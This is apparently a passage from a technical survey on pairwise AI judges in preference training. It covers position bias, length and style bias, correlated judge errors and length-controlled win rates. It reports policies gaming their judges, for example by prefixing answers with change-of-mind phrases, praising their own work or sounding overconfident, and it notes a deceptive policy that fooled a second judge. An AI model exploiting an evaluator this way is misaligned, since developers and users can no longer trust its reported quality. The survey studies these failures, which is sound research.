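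*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses another version, which forces the judge to choose in both orders and records a tie only if the choices conflict. If the judge's verdicts vary at random and a tie counts as half a win, this is the same as averaging. In the running example, a wins in both orders 32% of the time and the verdicts conflict 56% of the time, so its average score is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.6. But a judge that always gives its likelier verdict would pick whichever answer came first, so every comparison would be a tie and the preference for a would be lost. With a bias of 0.2, this happens to every pair with an order-free preference between 0.3 and 0.7.

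Such pairs can still carry information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness rating. If the answers differ by a small error, a tie loses a useful training signal, but if they differ only in tone, it keeps training from rewarding tone.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reduces the number of comparisons by arranging the answers in a ring. It compares each of 16 answers only with the next one, and the last with the first, which takes 16 calls instead of 120. Each answer is shown first once and second once, so a constant position bias cancels, but a bias that varies from pair to pair does not, because each answer is compared with a different answer in each position. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe but compares all pairs to get a better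 signal.

### What swapping leaves in place

The order-free preference still allows some exploits that depend on order. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, describe a bias they call superficial reflection, in which a judge favors the later answer because the text between the two reads like a change of mind. Their example is a line like "Wait, wait, wait let me think about it" before the second answer. A policy could start its own answers with those words.

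Suppose a policy changes its answer in a way that has no effect when the answer is shown first but raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80% when it is shown second. The order-free preference rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the position bias falls from 0 to −0.15. Half of the 30-point gain counts as preference, and neither randomizing the order nor averaging over both orders removes it. Declaring a tie when the two orders disagree has the same weakness, because a bad answer that wins only when shown second ties with a better one instead of losing to it.

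### Measured position bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Ignoring ties, this distance is the absolute value of the average c.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
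| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Small and cheap models tended to have more position bias, but GPT-5.4 had six times as much as its smaller version. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including both GPT-5.4 versions, so the figures may not hold when those models reason first. Repeating a query doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias, yet it agreed with itself almost perfectly (0.992) when it judged the same items again.

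The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had looked only mildly biased on MT-Bench, but on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 cases in which the order affected its verdict. Haiku favored the second position in 794 of these and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases, with 68 favoring the second position, 38 the first and the rest mixed, though some of this split may be noise. Biases in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a judge can appear almost neutral and still have a bias that varies with content, which is the kind a policy could exploit.

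In older results, the favored position changes within one family of models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the large version of PaLM 2 chose the same position before and after a swap in 18% of summary pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56%, nearly always the second. People are less affected by order, which changed the annotators' preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference by about 5%.

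Ordinary accuracy figures hide much of this order dependence. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, point out that a pair whose verdict flips with the order always counts as half right, because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. They tested three judges on pairs of images. Qwen3.5-9B was right 51.3% of the time in one order and 51.5% in the other, but 54.7% of its verdicts flipped. Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of 62.0% and a flip rate of 44.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an accuracy of 65.8% and a flip rate of 25.5%. These figures imply that both models were right on about 71% of the pairs where their own verdict stayed the same in both orders, so the larger model's advantage came mainly from flipping less often.

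The same arithmetic limits how biased the judges in the main pairwise experiment can have been. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained them from Qwen3-8B, the most biased model in the table. If the better answer came first half the time, a judge that is right on 90.0% of pairs can flip on at most 20% of them, and a judge that is right on 94.8% can flip on at most 10.4%. These limits apply to the test pairs and may not hold for the answers the policy wrote later.

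### Why close answers are the worst case

Position bias is usually strongest when the answers are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict more often when their scores were closer. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 0.127 to 0.380, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder pairs.

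Part of it is arithmetic. No probability can exceed 1, so c can't be larger than the smaller of p and 1 − p, and a judge that is certain about a pair has no room for bias. Statistical models of comparisons make this explicit. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, work going back to 1977 adds a term for order to the Bradley–Terry model:

J(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + κ).

With κ = 0.8, the position bias is 0.19 for two equally good answers and 0.04 for two answers whose rewards differ by 3.

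Self-play mostly compares answers of similar quality, so its comparisons are the most exposed to position bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) argues that this bias matters less when AI feedback is used for training than when it is used for ranking models, because in training both answers come from the same model. The bias then can't systematically favor one model over another, but it can still add noise to every update and reward content that works well in one position.

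### Judges trained to give the same verdict in both orders

A developer can also try to remove the bias from the judge. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic pairs, each with a known better answer. In one version, the judge saw both orders and earned a reward for each correct verdict. In another, it earned a reward only if both verdicts were correct. The results in the table are calculated from the paper's reported accuracies on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs from tasks with checkable solutions.

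| Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Right in one order only (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.2 | 48.4 | 21.4 |
| 8B, one random order per pair | 38.3 | 39.3 | 22.4 |
| 8B, both orders | 39.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 |
| 8B, reward only if right in both | 43.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| 70B, both orders | 61.2 | 22.8 | 16.0 |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference on this test compared with showing one random order. The consistency reward reduced the effect of order. Whitehouse and colleagues report that 28.7% of verdicts flipped with this reward, compared with 36.8% without it and 44.1% before training. But the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose by 5.8 points, slightly more than the share it got right in both. On JudgeBench, the share it got right in both orders rose by 3.4 points, and the share it got wrong in both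 rose by 1.0.

A judge that reverses its verdict less often when the answers are swapped helps policy training only if its verdicts also become more accurate, or if the developer lacks the budget to ask in both orders. Asking in both orders already turns an inconsistent verdict into a tie. But no correction for order fixes a verdict that is consistently wrong, so the wrong answer is rewarded each time.

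Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem, since there is no order to exploit. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter scoring judge on the same pairs. It ranked the two answers correctly in 53.8% of cases and tied them in 9.4%, which was better than any pairwise judge of that size did when it had to be right in both orders.

Other methods also target consistency. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning made a judge only 1.4 points more consistent across orders, and that its own self-training method helped considerably more. *ReflectRM* (2026) improves consistency by having the judge criticize its own analysis. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty for asymmetric verdicts to the judge's training loss, but keeps it small, which leaves some position bias. It then uses the judge to compare the policy's answers with a fixed anchor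 answer. If the policy's answer always takes the same slot in these comparisons, the remaining bias could affect training.

### The missing evidence from policy training

There is little evidence that a more consistent judge leads to a better policy. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their judges on benchmarks of answer pairs, not by using them to train a policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) later used the J1 approach to build a judge for training a policy, but that judge outputs scores, so the results can't show what consistency across answer orders contributes.

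*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers moved one 7-billion-parameter judge's score on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points, while the paper's own judge stayed stable. Its training method also randomizes the order when collecting rewards for the policy, which the paper claims further reduces the effect of position bias on the policy. That is plausible, but the test of the judges doesn't measure this effect.

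An experimenter could test this directly by training two policies with the same judge and the same fixed opponent, always showing the policy's answer first in one run and randomizing the order in the other. At each checkpoint, the judge would compare the policy's answers with the opponent's in both orders, which gives p and c separately. If c rises in the first run but not in the second, while p lags behind, the policy has learned to exploit its position. A high win rate when the policy's answer is shown first would not be enough evidence, because a constant bias toward the first answer produces one without any exploitation.

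## How do a judge's tastes for length and style enter the policy?

A judge's preference for long or well-formatted answers enters the policy through comparisons between answers that are otherwise similar. A preference too weak to matter when the judge compares different models can decide most comparisons between answers from the same model. Answers became 9% to 130% longer in training runs with SPPO and DNO, a related game-based method, but most of the improvement in win rate remained after an adjustment for length.

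### Similar answers make length decisive

Suppose a judge's verdict depends on the sum of two independent differences between the answers, one in quality and one in length. Answers from many models vary widely in quality, so let the quality difference have a standard deviation of 2 and the effect of the length difference a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances of independent quantities add up, so length accounts for

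0.5² / (2² + 0.5²) ≈ 6%

of the variance in the judge's preference. Two samples from one policy are usually much closer in quality. If the standard deviation of the quality difference is 0.3, the share of length becomes

0.5² / (0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 74%.

If both differences also follow normal distributions, the same judge behaves very differently on the two kinds of pair:

| | Answers from many models | Answers from one policy |
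|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the better answer | 92% | 67% |
| Judge picks the longer answer | 58% | 83% |

An accuracy test on answers from many models would make this judge look reliable and almost indifferent to length.

Choosing the best of several samples strengthens the effect. The answer the judge prefers out of five is on average 0.28 standard deviations longer than a typical answer when quality varies widely, and one standard deviation longer when the answers are close in quality.

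A scalar reward with the same two components has the same weakness if the training algorithm normalizes it within each group, as GRPO does. The updates stay at full size as the answers become more alike, so length accounts for a growing share of each update. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports substantial length bias in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on scores from an ordinary reward model.

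The example assumes that one policy's answers vary in length as much as answers from many models do, but they probably vary less. If the effect of length shrank in proportion to the quality difference, to 0.075, its share would stay at 6%. But length differences are likely to last longer than quality differences, because a policy can nearly always add another sentence, even when it may have no way left to improve its answer to an easy question.

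### Answer length in SPPO and DNO

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method, DNO, is designed in theory to approach a Nash equilibrium, but the version they ran is repeated DPO with carefully chosen pairs. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo judged five of the policy's answers and one of its own side by side on a six-point scale. Conciseness was one of the criteria in its instructions.

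The table compares their longest run, which used about 600,000 prompts, with Wu and colleagues' SPPO run on Mistral-7B. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column is the gain in length-controlled win rate divided by the gain in raw win rate, both measured since the start of training.

| Method | Round | Length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Share of gain that survives |
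|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Start | 1,676 | 14.72 | 17.11 | |
| SPPO | 1 | 1,855 | 23.51 | 24.79 | 87% |
| SPPO | 2 | 2,019 | 27.62 | 26.89 | 76% |
| SPPO | 3 | 2,163 | 31.02 | 28.53 | 70% |
| DNO | Start | 1,174 | 6.99 | 10.76 | |
| DNO | 1 | 2,795 | 10.67 | 8.96 | None |
| DNO | 2 | 2,782 | 16.94 | 14.61 | 39% |
| DNO | 3 | 2,539 | 26.74 | 21.81 | 56% |
| DNO | 4 | 3,033 | 29.08 | 22.93 | 55% |
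| DNO | 5 | 2,856 | 34.98 | 32.06 | 76% |
| DNO | 6 | 2,683 | 34.38 | 33.05 | 81% |

In SPPO, the share of the win-rate gain that remains after controlling for length falls each round. The third round added 3.4 points to the raw win rate but only 1.6 to the length-controlled one. The variance example predicts this pattern for a policy whose answers become more alike in quality, though a single run can't establish the cause. When SPPO started from Llama-3-8B, its answers grew only 9% longer over three rounds, and 92% of the gain remained after controlling for length.

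DNO's answers more than doubled in length in the first round, and the length-controlled win rate fell, so the apparent gain came entirely from length. After that, length no longer grew steadily, while both the raw and length-controlled win rates climbed. Rosset and colleagues describe the early jump as computation wasted on a spurious signal and say they would have liked to control it better.

A smaller DNO run partly tests the variance argument. On its training prompts, the policy's answers averaged 162 words at the start, 671 after one round, and 361 after the second. A variant that trained only on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer beat the policy's reached 359 words after the first round. The full method also trained on pairs of the policy's own answers, where length should matter more, and its answers did grow more. But it used more than twice as many of these pairs for the second round,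 and the answers became shorter, so the run supports the argument only weakly.

The gain that remains after controlling for length isn't a measure of real improvement either, because GPT-4 Turbo was both the training judge and the benchmark judge for DNO, so any other preference it has still counts as a gain. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer separately, the long run began at 6.88 out of 10, reached 7.42 in the second round and ended at 6.97. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, but this improvement is much smaller than the tripling of the length-controlled win rate.

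### The same oracle with different training methods

How much longer the answers get depends on more than the oracle. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with IPO, using the same prompts and the same oracle, PairRM, as for SPPO. IPO's answers grew from 1,693 characters after the first round to 2,660 after the second, while the raw win rate rose by 2.6 points and the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.7.

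Changing how SPPO estimates an answer's win rate also affected length. The standard version compares the answer with all five samples. When Wu and colleagues used only the best and worst samples, answers averaged 1,961 characters after three rounds instead of 2,163. The length-controlled win rate was almost the same, at 28.3% instead of 28.5%, but the raw rate was 2.8 points lower, so the additional comparisons mostly added length. One possible reason is that an estimate from two samples, one of which is the answer itself, cannot exceed 0.75, while an estimate from five can reach 0.9, so using two makes the updates gentler.

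PairRM's choices were less biased towards length than the trained policies' answers suggest. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the untrained model, its picks were on average 9% shorter than that model's usual answers. Its picks from the three SPPO models were at most 2.5% longer than usual, yet each round of training lengthened the answers by 7 to 11%. Wu and colleagues may still be right that IPO exploited a preference for length in PairRM, but the training method must have amplified that preference. SPPO and IPO also learn from the worst answer in each group, which may add to the lengthening if those answers tend to be short.

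### A reward for nothing but length

The clearest evidence of the effect of length alone predates most game-based methods. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models against scalar reward models. The datasets covered general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD).

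Singhal and colleagues first sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase happened within groups, and the rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The within-group share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Length also explained much of the reward model's accuracy. After they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

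They then replaced the reward model with a formula,

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all longer than the starting model's average answer. The next table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, with average lengths in tokens. The last column shows the result of sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest.

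| Dataset | Learned reward | Length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

A reward that ignored the content of the answers reproduced most or all of the simulated gain. This does not mean that the annotators looked only at length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples did worse than the length-trained policy's answers despite being longer, so training for length must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer still, but their win rates dropped to 53% and 51%.

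A longer answer can be a better one. The starting model's answers to the WebGPT questions averaged 100 tokens, which may be too short for a question that needs an explanation. Adjusting for length discounts useful detail along with padding, so some of the 30% of SPPO's gain that disappears under the adjustment may be real improvement. Some of the remaining 70% may come from the judge's preference for other features.

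### Length follows the reward in either direction

A policy can learn a judge's preference for length without any human comparisons. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to rewrite the short text that a search engine shows under a result. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, read up to ten results for a shopping query and chose the three most relevant. The policy earned its main reward when its rewritten text was among the three. When Smirnov removed the part of the reward that limited length, the policy wrote longer text than the competing texts.

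Training succeeded only after Smirnov let the policy see the other search results, though he changed other parts of the setup at the same time. He concludes that the judge's preferences are relative, so a text has to be better than its rivals rather than good in itself. This fits the game in which each player tries to make its answer slightly longer than its opponent's. In ordinary preference training, the policy doesn't see the competing answer and can only learn to exceed the usual length.

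Some rewards favor short answers instead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using a frozen network as the only source of reward. This network, called a critic, gives each solution a single score that predicts from its text whether it is correct. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, it scored longer ones lower. Li and colleagues fitted a correction that lowered the scores of short solutions and raised those of long ones, and applied it at different strengths. The accuracies below are on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

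| Strength of the correction | Change in length | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The policy learned to write shorter solutions without the correction and longer ones with the strongest correction. The run with the strongest correction also had the highest peak accuracy, so longer reasoning may have helped for a while, but the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the changed reward. In one run, the number of times a solution restated its answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9. The loss of accuracy tracked restatement much more closely than it tracked length.

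The drift stopped when Li and colleagues converted the corrected score to pass or fail. Any solution above a fixed threshold then earned the same reward, so changing its length further gained nothing. A pairwise verdict is also binary, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change length in self-play, where the threshold rises as the policy's own answers get longer.

### Lists, headings, confidence and self-praise

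Other features of style enter the policy in the same way as length. Zhou and colleagues count a preference for such a feature as a bias only if it changes the verdict while the quality of the answer stays the same. They treat a judge's failure to notice a mistake in the reasoning as an ordinary error rather than a bias. In their examples, which are about whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, the wrong answer can gain an advantage from a bold heading, the word "undoubtedly", or a citation of an invented reference work. They also list flattery, an upbeat tone and needless technical detail.

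Formatting seems to have less influence than length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a method for removing a reward model's preference for a chosen feature. Applying it to Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, made nearly all of the reward models tested more accurate, but the improvement was smaller than for length. The paper cites this as evidence that length bias is more common.

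A feature that is either present or absent, unlike length, can influence training only while some of the policy's answers have it and others don't. Suppose a list raises an answer's standing with the judge by 0.5, and the quality difference again has a standard deviation of 0.3. If one answer in 20 contains a list, lists account for about 21% of the variance in the judge's preference. If half of the answers do, the share is 58%. Once every answer contains one, the share is zero, but by then the policy no longer produces answers without lists that the judge could prefer. The REINFORCE policy of Gupta and colleagues included lists in nearly all its answers, while their Nash-EMA policy, which also wrote long answers, left lists out of many.

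Confidence and self-praise can also enter the policy by affecting how the judge interprets the rest of the answer. An answer that claims to meet every requirement gives the judge an argument for preferring it. The policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge exploited this by praising its own work. Judges that compare answers are probably the most vulnerable, given Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting test.

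### What laboratories report about their own judges

Companies that train large models with pairwise judges have encountered these problems too. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a judge used for tasks such as creative writing. The judge compared the model's answer with a fixed reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. MiniMax found that its judges preferred longer outputs to better, more concise ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

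MiniMax first tried to correct the judge before training the policy. It varied the length and quality of the judge's training examples, added examples designed to expose weaknesses, and changed the judge's architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. The variance example may explain why, since a judge can look unbiased on a varied test set and still favor length among one policy's answers. MiniMax then monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers got longer without a matching improvement in task success. It also clipped and normalized rewards to reduce the influence of extreme values. The report gives no figures for how much any of this helped.

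Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used its Kimi K2 model to judge the model's own answers. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how one instance of the model compared pairs of answers from another against written criteria. According to a summary by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the criteria included rules against opening with praise and against justifying the answer, which suggests that Moonshot had seen or expected these habits. The rules target the kind of self-promotion that Liu, Yu and colleagues later observed, but they don't stop an answer from sounding more certain than it should.

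Moonshot also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. This should help it recognize correct work, but results from mathematics problems provide little information about whether the judge overrates essays with a confident tone.

NVIDIA's reports show that the choice of judge affects answer length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept length much more stable. The policy trained with the smaller reward model also had a large gap between its Arena-Hard scores with and without style control. According to the report, accuracy on RewardBench doesn't always predict which reward model will train the better policy, partly because some are easier to exploit.

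Even with a large judge, length needs separate controls. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that answers could lengthen rapidly when the policy trained on its pairwise judge's verdicts alone. NVIDIA added an adjustment that favors the shorter answers within each group, and a bonus for concise answers that also score well. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* keeps both measures, even though its judge is a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each answer. Some of the growth may not come from the judge's preferences. NVIDIA wanted to cut redundant reasoning as well as long answers, and a model may write more reasoning because it improves the answer.

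Better training can also reduce a small judge's effect on length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used two pairwise judges, each with 7 billion parameters, to train the same policy for 100 steps. One judge was trained only on whether its verdicts were right, and the other also on written human feedback. The second judge led to shorter answers, which beat the baseline by an average margin of 12.9% across four evaluation judges. The paper takes the shorter answers as confirmation that quality had improved. Their brevity rules out length as the cause of the margin, but the evaluation judges could still have favored them for their tone or formatting.

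## How can one tell whether a higher win rate is a real improvement?

A higher win rate shows that a judge prefers the new answers. To tell whether they are better, one needs evidence that the judge's own mistakes could not have produced. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and correcting for length removes only one known bias. Searching for exploits can reveal other biases, but it misses errors that every judge shares. Even human comparisons are inconclusive if the raters cannot check the claims in an answer.

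### What the training judge can tell

A policy's win rate against itself is always one half, so only its win rate against a fixed opponent can show progress. But if the judge used in training also decides those comparisons, a higher win rate shows only that training succeeded in optimizing for that judge.

Suppose a policy is level with its opponent and then learns an exploit that the judge always prefers. Once 60% of its answers contain the exploit, its win rate under the judge is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If people would prefer the answers with the exploit only 10% of the time, its true win rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 26%. A large real improvement could produce the same 80% win rate under the training judge.

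### When a second judge helps

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of bad answers that two judges wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the first judge errs on 10% of bad answers and the second on 5%. Both err on 0.5% of bad answers if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the first judge also makes every error the second makes. Dividing by the first judge's error rate gives the share of its errors that the second repeats, which is 5% if the errors are independent and 50% if they overlap fully. This share matters most after training, because a policy that exploits the first judge produces answers that judge gets wrong.

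| Correlation of errors | Both judges wrong | First judge's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 50% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations on 15 open-weight models that judged whether fixed claims were true. Using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Choosing a judge from another family therefore helps only a little. Pairing models across families rather than within one lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular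 pair is better than relying on the developer's name. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

A stronger second judge makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to match the first judge's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. This fits the case in which GPT-4.1 overrated a deceptive policy that had trained against a different judge.

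Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. On RewardBench, where the judges had to pick the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0. The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote in every condition, although identifying that judge required human labels. Unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that accuracy would almost never have been unanimously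 wrong.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Swapping the order of two answers gives a similar check, because two judges that both pick whichever answer comes first have each contradicted themselves. Once Gorbett and colleagues had removed a general tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in models' written verdicts. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The order-swap check would likewise miss an exploit that wins in both orders under both judges, because neither judge contradicts itself.

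### Calculating a length-controlled win rate

Evaluators correct for length bias more often than any other bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual correction for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. The benchmark did not originally correct for length, because human raters had shown a similar preference for longer answers on the data its creators examined. Once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard, longer answers could raise a model's score even where human raters would probably not have preferred them.

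The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ).

Here θ measures how much the judge prefers the model to the baseline in general. ΔL is the two answers' difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is a fitted coefficient (not Kohli's correlation). The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probability over all 805 prompts.

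Suppose the first and last terms add up to −0.4 on every prompt, φ is 1, and the model's longer answers make the tanh term 0.6. The raw win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.6) = 55%, and the length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4) = 40%. The judge prefers the model's answers as they are, but the regression predicts that the judge would prefer the baseline's if both answers were equally long.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers. Its raw win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also lowered three leading leaderboard entries with PairRM in their names by eight places each. PairRM is the small oracle used to train SPPO. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94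 to 0.98, though with 38 models this difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

The regression can attribute losses to short length when the answers lost because they were bad. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the simplest version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

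The method also needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If nearly all of a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the judge would compare answers of equal length. This may affect Tang and colleagues' long SPPO run. By the ninth round, the policy's answers were about two thirds longer than the baseline's, so the length-controlled win rates from the last rounds are probably the least reliable.

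Other biases remain even when the correction for length works. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much judges favor answers from themselves and from related models, and found that controlling for length left these estimates almost unchanged. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred Markdown formatting to plain prose at rates of 0.73 to 0.97, compared with 0.57 for people, although the human rate comes from two people judging only 30 pairs. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features, such as lists. But someone has to think of each feature first, and one such as "restates the request with invented requirements" would be hard to anticipate.

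### Searching where preference models disagree

Disagreement among several preference models can point to errors that nobody has thought of. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, the source of the √K bound, tested this with five small models, each trained on a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash served as the gold judge and labelled all the data. Disagreement was measured by how much the five predicted probabilities varied on 37,614 new comparisons. In the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least, their average prediction matched the gold judge's verdict 92.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

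Disagreement among the five models is useful for choosing which comparisons to check, but checking only the most disputed tenth would miss most errors. The average prediction was wrong on 40.6% of that tenth and 24.3% of all comparisons, so the tenth contained only about 17% of the errors. Selecting the tenth where the average prediction was closest to 50% is simpler and worked better, with an error rate of 47.5%. The five models also started from the same network and learned from the same gold judge, so they may share biases. If they all favor confident answers, for example, they will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

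The researchers then trained two language models to search for disputed comparisons. The first, called the leader, answers a prompt. The second, the follower, sees the prompt and the leader's answer and writes an alternative. The follower is rewarded for making the five preference models disagree about the pair, while the leader is trained to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. KL penalties keep both close to the 1.5-billion-parameter model they started from. In one disputed pair, the leader correctly names S. Truett Cathy as the founder of the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, and the follower adds a guess that the "S." stands for Stephen.

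The table compares the trained pair of models with the same pair before training. A comparison counts as highly disputed if its disagreement would put it in the top tenth for the untrained pair. It counts as an error if the average prediction contradicts the gold judge.

| Share of generated comparisons | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Highly disputed | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Highly disputed and an error | 4.4% | 9.6% |
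| Errors, disputed or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the yield of disputed errors, yet the untrained pair produced more errors overall. About 44% of the untrained pair's disputed comparisons were errors, against 29.7% for the trained pair. Generating answers is cheaper than having people label them, so a developer could find more errors for the same labelling budget by generating more answers with the untrained pair and labelling only the most disputed ones. The trained pair might still find different kinds of error, but the error counts don't measure this. The researchers have not yet tested whether correcting the errors they found makes a preference model harder to exploit.

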